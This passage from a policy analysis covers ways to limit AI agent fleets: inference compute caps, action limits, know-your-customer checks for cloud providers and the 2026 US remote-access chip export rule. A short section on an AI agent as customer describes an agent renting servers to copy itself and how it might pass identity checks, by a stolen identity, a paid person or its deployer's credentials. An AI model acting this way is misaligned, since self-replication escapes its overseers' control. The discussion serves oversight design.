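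A lower limit would work better against large fleets. If it were set at 1% of training compute, the 100,000 agents would reach it in just over a day and the 7,400 agents in about 16 days. But it would still allow 10,000 of the long hacking attempts, and it would miss the case that worries Ord. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, then 10,000 times as much is 10 million tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the compute needed to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model.

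Caputo acknowledges that the scheme would be intrusive, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customers were doing. Caputo also acknowledges that dangerous uses might not need unusual amounts of compute, and the calculations above support this doubt. The cloud company would also have to know which model was running and how much compute went into it. It cannot see deployers who buy tokens from a model provider, so the provider would have to take on the duty for them.

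Ord suggests a different fix, which keeps the rule based on the model and avoids counting inference. The law could cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above 10²⁴ FLOP whose developers have trained them to make good use of long reasoning. However, developers now commonly train new models to reason, so the reasoning condition might exclude very few models, and the effect could be close to lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP.

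### Four objections, and a limit on actions

Osogami's four objections to inference limits apply wherever the threshold is set. First, the gains from more inference compute vary with the model and the task. Second, several parties can run the same agent in parallel. Third, one run can reuse another's stored results. Fourth, some agents may keep learning after release. An agent that finds a good series of steps through long reasoning can retrain itself to produce them immediately, so its measured inference compute falls as its ability rises.

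Reused results are a serious problem for a limit on each run but less of one for a monthly total, which counts compute across all runs. Parallel use weakens any limit that applies to each party separately. Uneven gains and continued learning make any particular number hard to justify, although further research could make the gains easier to predict.

Osogami's alternative is to limit how many consecutive actions an agent can take and to raise that limit gradually. The reasoning is the same as for a training threshold, where a regulator might accept an increase from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP if models trained with 10²⁴ have proved very safe. Calling an outside service or contacting a person would count towards the limit, but writing a token or updating an internal note might not.

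For groups of agents, Osogami proposes counting all their connected actions together, in what he calls an action graph. This would stop a fleet from escaping the limit by handing a job from one instance to the next. A central controller could keep the count, and agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance.

Developers or deployers would submit to a regulator the list of actions the agent may take, a proposed limit on the number of actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would then count its own actions and stop at the limit, and companies that break the rules would face legal penalties.

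The evidence would be expensive to collect. If a regulator required 300,000 failure-free runs at each step, enough to detect failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, raising the limit from 10 actions to 100, one action at a time, would take 27 million runs. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomous agents, so he may not see this as a flaw. A bigger weakness is that the companies define what counts as an action. They could define a single action to cover a great deal of work, and the regulator would have to notice this when reviewing the list.

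### Choosing a unit

An inference rule could use at least five units of measurement. Each covers some operators and misses others, and operators can stay below the limit in a different way under each one.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | How an operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | One very long effort, such as a 50-million-token hacking attempt | Thousands of short tasks | Divide the job, save the results and start a new task |
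| Compute per customer per month | Large fleets that run for days or weeks | Brief, cheap attacks | Open several accounts or use several providers |
| Peak concurrent capacity | Anyone able to start a large fleet at short notice | Slow work on a few chips; customers who buy tokens and rent no chips | Spread the chips over several companies, or run fewer for longer |
| Number of agents | Fleets too large for their operator to supervise | One agent with a huge budget | Give one agent several roles, or run agents one after another |
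| Length of autonomous operation | Long plans that no person has checked | Many short runs at once | Hand over to a new instance, or have a person approve everything unread |

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 100 billion output tokens per customer per month. The fleet of 7,400 agents would reach it in about three days. The port of Bun, at 690 million output tokens, would use less than 1% of it, and 100 long hacking attempts would use at most 5%. But if the fleet's owner split it evenly among ten accounts, each would stay just below the limit. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider can tell that the ten accounts belong to one customer.

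An advantage of capping peak capacity is that a compute provider knows the customer's capacity when it signs the contract, without looking at what the customer runs. US export policy already includes a limit on accessible chip capacity. But a cap mostly affects speed, because 100 agents working for ten days can do as much as 1,000 agents working for one day if the work divides evenly. A cap therefore matters when speed is the danger, as in an attack that has to finish before anyone responds, and much less when the work can wait.

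The number of agents is easy to understand but hard to define, because many instances share the same chips and one instance can start and stop others. Compute per task is also hard to define, because the operator decides what a task is. A threshold based on each customer's total monthly compute, with peak capacity as a second trigger for customers who rent chips, depends least on definitions that the operator controls. Small, harmful jobs would still have to be addressed by limiting the number of actions an agent can take, and someone other than the agent would need to count them.

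### Training compute as a first filter

Training thresholds are still useful. They are easy to apply, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin and few companies can afford very large training runs. Caputo credits them with keeping the burden on large companies and away from users. Ord adds that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. In a February 2025 essay he warned that inference could break the whole approach, but by October he had concluded that it did not necessarily mean abandoning thresholds.

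Ansari also defends training compute as a first screen before other checks. The obvious next check is to test what the model can do with a large inference budget. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers of systemic-risk models to take inference into account. Models below the threshold would be tested this way only if the Commission chose to examine them. Ord notes that the EU Act would allow regulators to rely more on capability tests, whereas California's law would not.

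The threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, and moving it reduces one error but increases the other. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Raising the threshold would exempt the less capable of these, but also more models that become dangerous with enough inference. Keeping it where it is means evaluating more models that may turn out to be harmless. While the number of models is in the tens, that seems better than leaving dangerous models without scrutiny, because an unnecessary evaluation wastes only some money and staff time.

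Even a well-chosen training threshold regulates the wrong party if the goal is to control fleets. It places duties on the company that trained the model, but the person who runs 100,000 agents may never have trained a model. A comparable first filter for operators would measure the chips they rent or the tokens they buy. Ansari found that the large model providers already record tokens for billing, but adding up each operator's tokens also requires knowing which accounts belong to that operator.

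## Identifying the customers who rent compute

The law requires banks to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a client is, who owns it and what it wants the account for. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require the same checks from companies that rent out large numbers of AI chips. They wanted to identify customers who were training very large models and left inference for later work, but most of the steps would be the same for a customer who rents chips to run agents.

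### The steps of a check

The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and a list of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and owners, it also collects each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. It then checks all this against government registries at home and abroad.

The provider also has to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's test, which covers anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or through other companies, or who has substantial control over it. If five people own 20% each, none meets the ownership test, so the provider has to find out who makes the decisions. It should also ask whether the customer plans to rent the chips to someone else.

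The customer then explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. Providers can't easily verify this explanation, and some sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing a customer's data. But providers can compare the explanation with the order, including how many chips the customer wants and how those chips are connected.

The provider would report a customer to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce if it found that the customer was on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions, or had strong links to a country of concern. It would also report a customer that could not show where its money came from or that asked for far more compute than leading models normally need. The provider would keep a record of each large request it approved or refused, and the government could order it to suspend a customer.

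Only customers above a compute threshold would go through the full check. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert into a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggest a warning when a customer reaches 50% of the threshold and another at 80%. A customer who reaches 100% without having passed the check would lose access.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's training threshold. An H100 chip can perform at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so a provider that assumes peak speed would set the limit at 2.8 million chip-hours, with warnings at 1.4 million and 2.2 million. Egan and Heim expect few surprises at this scale, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team. They also expect most customers to use far less or far more than the threshold.

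### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues, who include Egan, make identity checks part of a broader set of duties. They give compute providers four roles:

- **Securer:** protects models and customer data from theft and attack.
- **Record keeper:** stores usage data and links it to real people and companies, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- **Verifier:** confirms who the customer is and certain facts about its work, such as whether a model has any licence it needs.
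- **Enforcer:** restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules, or shuts down an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

Compute providers have been compared to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding on the government's behalf. Rules are easier to enforce on rented chips than on chips a customer owns. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a cloud customer has computing power only from moment to moment, and the provider can withdraw it at any time.

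### The US attempt

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers before opening an account. They would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, and the IP address, date and time of each login. They would also have had to apply the same 25% ownership test and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Their foreign resellers would have had to run equivalent checks, and a cloud company would have had to drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings.

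Most of this information would stay with the cloud company. Each year the company would send Commerce a description of its procedures and the number of foreign accounts it had not verified, but not a list of customers. But if it learned that a foreign customer's order could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, it would have 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected dates of the training run. The company would not have to file a similar report on a foreign customer who ran such a model on thousands of chips.

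American customers were exempt if all their beneficial owners were also "US persons", a category that included anyone located in the United States. An American company with only such owners could therefore have rented enough chips to run 100,000 agents without any check under the rule.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the training reports. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the reports lost their basis, but the identity checks came from his own order. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

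The rule was probably still unfinished in January 2026, because a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have ordered Commerce to write very similar rules within 180 days. The draft, by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have required cloud companies to verify all foreign customers and to notify the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term taken from US tax law. Commerce would have banned any such customer it found using the service to develop or carry out cyberattacks.

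The bill that Gottheimer and Representative John Moolenaar announced in June appears to be much weaker. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The law now generally prohibits these companies from giving customer records to the government, so a company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk.

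Accounts of the June bill conflict. Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify their users, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes a KYC requirement. But the official title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* mentions only exceptions for notifying the government, which fits voluntary reporting better. Allowing companies to report suspicions is of limited use if they have never had to find out who their customers are.

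### Customers who only run models

These proposals differ in how they would treat a customer who rents chips for a fleet of agents and never trains anything:

| Proposal | Whom the provider must identify | Effect on a customer who only runs models |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Customers above a threshold set for training | A full check only if its chip-hours reach the threshold |
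| Commerce's proposed rule (2024) | Foreign customers, whatever they do | An identity check if foreign, but no AI report |
| Draft House bill (January 2026) | Foreign customers | An identity check if foreign, although the bill's title mentions only training |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Apparently nobody | The provider may report suspected misuse |

None of these has yet produced a binding duty to identify such customers, so what remains is the customer checks in US export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access to export-controlled chips that could add to those checks. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) advises cloud companies to prepare for closer scrutiny of foreign users, particularly those with possible ties to China.

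The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 but did not adopt would not have covered customers who buy tokens. It applied to services on which customers can run software of their choice, which someone sending prompts to a hosted model can't do. It would also have let Commerce exempt cloud companies with good anti-abuse programmes from the identity checks, though not from the training reports. An exempt company would have had to watch for signs of cyberattacks, but would not have had to identify a foreign customer running a fleet of agents.

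Egan and Heim's threshold would eventually cover a large fleet if it applied to every customer regardless of purpose. The pool of 750 H100s that can run about 7,400 agents would use 2.8 million chip-hours in 156 days. At 10% utilisation, counting chip-hours is about ten times as strict on this fleet as counting the operations it performs, because the provider also bills for idle time. Yet the first warning would come only after 78 days, too late to stop a cyberattack that takes hours.

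### Splitting an order between providers

A customer can avoid the warnings by splitting its purchases among several providers. If it buys 30% of the threshold from each of five providers, it has 150% in total but stays below the 50% warning at each one. Bank customers do the same thing when they break up large cash deposits to stay under the reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

Customers can split inference across providers much more easily than training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange data very quickly, so developers prefer one large cluster, which Egan and Heim find somewhat reassuring. Separate agents don't need such fast connections between chips. The 7,400 agents could run on 150 chips at each of five providers with little loss of output, and the first warning at any provider would then come after 390 days instead of 78.

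Shared records would solve the problem when a customer uses its real name. If the five providers added up their totals, the sum would reach 50% when each had supplied 10%, and 100% when each had supplied 20%. A customer that set up five shell companies would be harder to catch, because the providers would have to match beneficial owners, payment details or login addresses instead of company names.

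Sharing customer information can hurt cloud companies commercially, since they compete with each other, and US antitrust law may restrict it. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance or Congress to pass an exemption, and they note that US competition authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The companies would still have to add up those customers' usage, and a customer trying to hide its total could buy the rest of its compute from a provider outside the scheme.

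The 2024 rule made a small start on this. Companies that joined a consortium to share and analyse data about abuse would have had a better chance of an exemption from the identity checks. But the consortium was meant to detect cyberattacks, and the rule did not require it to add up each customer's compute.

### Privacy, cost and the experience of banks

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) discuss know-your-customer (KYC) checks as one response to models that become more capable with extra inference. They cite the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which objects that KYC for cloud companies is incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. They also say that nobody has investigated in depth whether oversight by cloud companies is commercially, technically or legally feasible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company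 sells cloud computing, so they have reason to know the difficulties and perhaps to stress them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites banking as evidence that KYC costs a lot and achieves little. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and record who made them. In one year, according to Cato, the reporting regime cost $59 billion and generated 28 million reports but led to only 275 investigations by the US tax authority, about one for every 100,000 reports. The comparison leaves out investigations by other agencies and any crimes the checks deterred, so it probably understates the benefit, but the volume of unused reports is still a serious problem.

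Egan and Heim draw a different lesson from the same history, which is that a scheme for compute needs real penalties from the start. For more than a decade after 1972, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and many banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. Egan and Heim expect the costs of a compute scheme to be low, because it would cover a few very large customers who have already given most of this information to their banks.

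That reply is convincing for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, but less so for fleets, because a threshold that high would miss most of them. A threshold low enough to cover a few hundred chips would also cover many ordinary businesses, and the scheme would start to resemble the bank reports that Cato criticises.

Cato also argues that identity checks "filter for candor, more so than criminality". In its example, a security tester working for a hospital and a member of a ransomware gang type the same prompt. An AI company could tell them apart only by knowing who they were, and the criminal would lie. This is a good argument against relying on what customers say about their purpose. It is weaker against checks on documents, ownership and payment, which make lying harder and leave a trail for investigators. Goemans and colleagues suggest that verified identities could also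 help clear honest customers. A sudden rise in inference might justify a closer look at one account but be normal for a verified security company.

The records are also a risk. Cato warns that if an AI company monitors what customers do with a model, its descriptions of their security work would give a hacker or a corrupt employee a list of weak points across thousands of companies. The Commerce rule would have required cloud companies to store less sensitive information, mainly identities, payments and logins, and to protect it with measures such as encryption. A shared register of who uses how much compute would still be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. It would be safer if it held only totals for customers near the threshold.

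Strict checks could also drive customers away. Cato expects people with something to hide to spread their tasks across accounts and providers or to run open-weight models on their own hardware. Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the US acts alone, customers who value privacy may move to countries with looser rules. They propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for the checks banks run on their customers and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Such a body could work for compute as long as most large data centres are in countries willing to cooperate.

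### When the customer is an AI agent

Egan and Heim briefly raise the possibility that the customer is an AI system trying to get more computing power, for example to copy itself. They recommend checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. The 2024 rule would have effectively excluded AI systems as customers, because it defined a customer as an individual or an organisation, and an individual as a natural person. An agent could fill in the forms, but the account would have to be in the name of a person or company.

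RepliBench (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on skills they would need to replicate themselves, including renting servers and copying a model onto them. The best models could set up servers with cloud companies but struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The institute concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. This suggests that identity checks were an obstacle for an agent acting alone in early 2025. Models have improved much since then, and an agent could also use a stolen identity or pay a person to open the account.

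If an agent's deployer has given it the password to a cloud account, the agent can order more servers without opening a new account, under the name of a customer who has already passed every check. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would review a customer again when its use grows well beyond the project it described. The provider could then ask the customer whether a person had approved the order, preferably by telephone, since the agent might also be answering the customer's email.

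## Export licences for remote access to AI chips

The US government can use export controls to forbid a compute provider to serve a particular customer. Since 19 November 2026, these controls have covered large rentals of AI chips located outside the US to companies from China and other places under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export control, introduced them in an interim final rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". The rule took effect immediately, but the public can still comment on it. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text.

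### Why renting abroad fell outside export control

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, such as a chip shipped abroad or software sent to or downloaded by someone abroad. A customer who rents a chip over a network receives neither the chip nor a copy of the software. On that basis, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

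In October 2022, the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A year later, BIS also barred exporters from sending the chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that this wording did not expressly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

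According to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that suppliers might need a licence if foreign data centres used the chips to train models for Chinese companies, because such models could help military intelligence or weapons programmes. The warning concerned training, so it gave little guidance on Chinese companies that rented chips to run agents.

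Some of the rentals were large. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to about 2,300 chips. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by a data-centre services company, says those chips were in Indonesia. It also says that the Chinese technology company Tencent secured 15,000 chips through the Japanese provider Datasection for $1.2 billion. Both deals were for chips from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100.

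### Who needs a licence

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides or will provide companies from a restricted country with more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power. TPP (total processing performance) is the export-control measure of a chip's computing capacity. The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo, more than 20 in all, plus Macau. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

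According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duty applies not only to the original seller but to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as aimed at data centres outside the United States, which suggests that a Chinese company could still rent chips inside the United States without triggering it.

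Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS will review licence applications for remote access case by case. By contrast, BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for most direct sales to restricted countries.

### Counting to 12 million

The threshold adds up the TPP of all the chips to which restricted companies have access. For one chip:

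**TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation**

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to just over 750 H100s, and the number is the same for the H200.

The limit allows fewer of the newer chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of NVIDIA's more advanced chips. That figure matches the B200, a Blackwell chip that performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so counts for 36,000 TPP. If INF Tech and Tencent rented chips like these, INF Tech had about seven times the new limit and Tencent about 45 times.

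TPP measures only arithmetic, so it is an unreliable guide to how many agents a customer can run. A GB300 counts for up to about 60,000 TPP, because regulators use the bit length that gives the highest result. If each chip runs as many agents as it did in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, a customer at the limit could run about 1,000 agents on 750 H200s or about 11,500 on 200 GB300s.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, so renting 800 H100s for one afternoon exceeds it but renting 700 all year does not.

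Operators can't stay below the limit just by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the rule combines "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as a unified whole. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the term can cover a cloud service spread over many sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

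Law firms differ on which customers' use to add together when applying the limit. WilmerHale describes the limit as a total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves, while Katten describes it as applying to a restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the limit under WilmerHale's reading, but under Katten's each would be at about 13% of it.

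### What a supplier must know

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. It has to ask the data centre what checks it runs on its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

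The customer-identification rule Commerce proposed in 2024 would have required US cloud companies to check their customers' identities. The new rule instead requires chip suppliers to press foreign data centres to run these checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may also need information about their customers' customers, because a restricted company can rent through an intermediary, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to it.

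Suppose a data centre in Germany bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and rents 700 of them to a company in Shanghai. It needs no licence to do so. If the company asks for 100 more chips in 2027, the total passes 12 million TPP and the German operator must apply for a licence before providing them. The rule treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a term for handing over controlled goods within a foreign country, even though the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn recipients in writing that such a change needs approval.

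Export rules often exempt a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster reports that nobody may rely on this *de minimis* exemption if they know of a prohibited use, so an operator with that knowledge cannot avoid the rules by putting the chips into a foreign-made server.

### Existing services, recommender systems and five more countries

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale finds the provision legally unclear because the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. Operators could still have a strong reason to comply, because they will want to buy more American chips.

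Data centres do not need a licence for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, as online shops and social media do. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it made. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content, so chips that run language-model agents cannot qualify. Katten points out that the exception is inconsistent with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

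A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers chips more likely to reach prohibited users from these countries than from others. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. Commerce can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the rule also imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties.

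### Training, inference and bought tokens

For a Chinese company that rents chips itself, the threshold measures capacity, so 1,000 H100s require a licence whether the company uses them to train one model or to run inference for thousands of agents.

In practice, the limit restricts large training runs more than it restricts fleets of agents. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's training threshold. The same chips could run about 7,400 agents from the first day, according to the formula for converting chips to agents.

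The rule also covers some customers from unrestricted countries. According to Katten, it applies when such a customer trains models for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or provides the company with models. Jones Day similarly refers to remote access used "to train or supply models". A data centre could therefore fall under the licence requirement if it rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean company that uses them to host a model for a Chinese bank.

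A Chinese company that only buys tokens does not need a licence, because the duty to get one applies to those who supply or hold the chips. Its purchases could still trigger that duty, depending on what "providing models" means. The phrase could mean only handing over a model's parameters, or also selling access to a hosted model. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a company that wants a fleet of agents can get much the same work from bought tokens as from rented chips.

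Even on that reading, someone would have to decide how to measure the customer's share. Suppose a model provider runs 10,000 H100s abroad and sells 5% of its tokens to Chinese companies. Their share is equivalent to 500 chips, which is below the limit. But if all 10,000 chips count because they serve Chinese companies, the total is 13 times the limit. The data centre could calculate the smaller figure only if the model provider told it how many tokens each restricted customer had bought. Neither Katten nor Jones Day gives a method for measuring the share, so the rule's effect on token sales is uncertain for now.

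### The dispute over legal authority

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, says that existing controls do not clearly cover chips rented through the cloud and that the bill would fix this. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule in November. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027. IAPS considers the definition of cloud infrastructure in the Senate version, S. 3519, too narrow.

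BIS had asked Congress to pass the bill. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed new powers, and questions whether it has the authority to impose every part of the rule. BIS can reply that it is still regulating goods. It has long required licences for exports for particular uses or to particular users. In the rule's text, it calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

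That reply is strongest for new shipments, where a supplier sends a chip across a border and knows who will use it. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company bought legally years ago, because only the remote customer changes. If a court rejected that part of the rule, suppliers would still have to consider remote access in future sales, but data centres could more freely use the chips they already have.

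BIS also claims that some offshore renting was already unlawful. It says the older control required a licence if a restricted company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. National Law Review treats the claim as a retroactive ban, because BIS had never expressly said that the 2023 words "for an entity" covered rented computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "contestable".

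NVIDIA had adopted a similar test shortly before the rule came out. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that the company told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A test based on share can give the opposite answer to one based on quantity:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | More than half of capacity? | Above 12 million TPP? |
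|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 H100s | Yes | No, about 9.5 million |
| 10,000 H100s | 4,000 H100s | No | Yes, about 63 million |

If NVIDIA measures business by capacity, the larger data centre meets its condition while supplying enough chips for about 40,000 agents. The new rule is much better suited to limiting a fleet, because the number of agents depends on how many chips the customer has, not on who rents the rest.

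### The country caps that the rule replaced

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that would have been largely exempt. Countries under an arms embargo would have had almost no access. Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had a cap on total TPP.

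Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculates that a company with the right certification could have used over six times the amount otherwise allowed for its whole country. Companies without certification would have competed for what remained of the national cap. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s, would have been exempt from both the licence and the cap.

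| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Remote access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Chips in a country | Computing power available to restricted companies |
| Effect on a Polish company running its own agents in Poland | Competes for a national quota, unless its order is small or it has approval | No limit |
| Effect on a Chinese company renting chips in Germany | No quota on Germany | Data centre needs a licence above 12 million TPP |
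| Volume that needs no licence | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year | 12 million TPP of access at any one time |

The Diffusion Rule volume in the last row was annual, so a recipient could have ordered another 1,700 H100s every year, but the new limit doesn't grow with time.

Concern about agents played some part in the older rule. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) mentioned that advances in AI increasingly supported agents that could interact with digital and physical systems. A national cap would have limited the total number of agents that most of the world could run, including harmless ones. The 2026 rule does not limit that total, and it applies to a fleet, whatever its size, only if a restricted company uses or benefits from it.

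Industry objected strongly to the caps. SIA (2025), the trade association of American chip companies, complained that the government would ration mainstream computing products regardless of how customers used them. The new rule avoids much of that burden by focusing on certain customers, but it depends more on knowing who those customers are. It is harder for a government to find a hidden Chinese owner of a Polish company than to count the chips that enter Poland.

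### Benefits, costs and ways round

The case for the rule is that if a Chinese company can't buy 10,000 chips but can rent the same chips remotely in Malaysia, the sales ban mainly adds the cost of renting. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. The economist Haishi Li predicts in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that the rule will raise costs for Chinese AI companies and slow their innovation.

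Li also expects Chinese chipmakers to gain, because their foreign competitors are losing access to the market. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer NVIDIA's chips and that domestic makers can't meet demand, though this could start to change in 2027. If he is right, the rule may restrict Chinese fleets most in its first years. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures.

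Data centres outside China have to do much of the compliance work. They must trace the owners of their customers, rewrite contracts so that they can suspend a service, and keep count of computing power across their sites. Katten expects lenders to ask for the same information before they finance a project. The five added countries face licence requirements even for chips that have nothing to do with China, but American companies operating there are exempt, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

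The most obvious way to avoid the licence requirement is to stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected providers. Five data centres with 700 H100s each would together supply about 55 million TPP, more than four times the limit. As with identity checks, splitting the work is little trouble for the owner of a fleet. The rule lets BIS inform particular suppliers that they need a licence, but BIS would first have to notice that a customer was splitting its work between them.

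A Chinese company could also hide behind an intermediary or buy tokens from a foreign model provider. Smuggling remains possible, and Tom's Hardware reports that advanced NVIDIA chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. This threat gives governments in Southeast Asia a reason to inspect their data centres, but may also encourage them to buy chips elsewhere once good alternatives exist.

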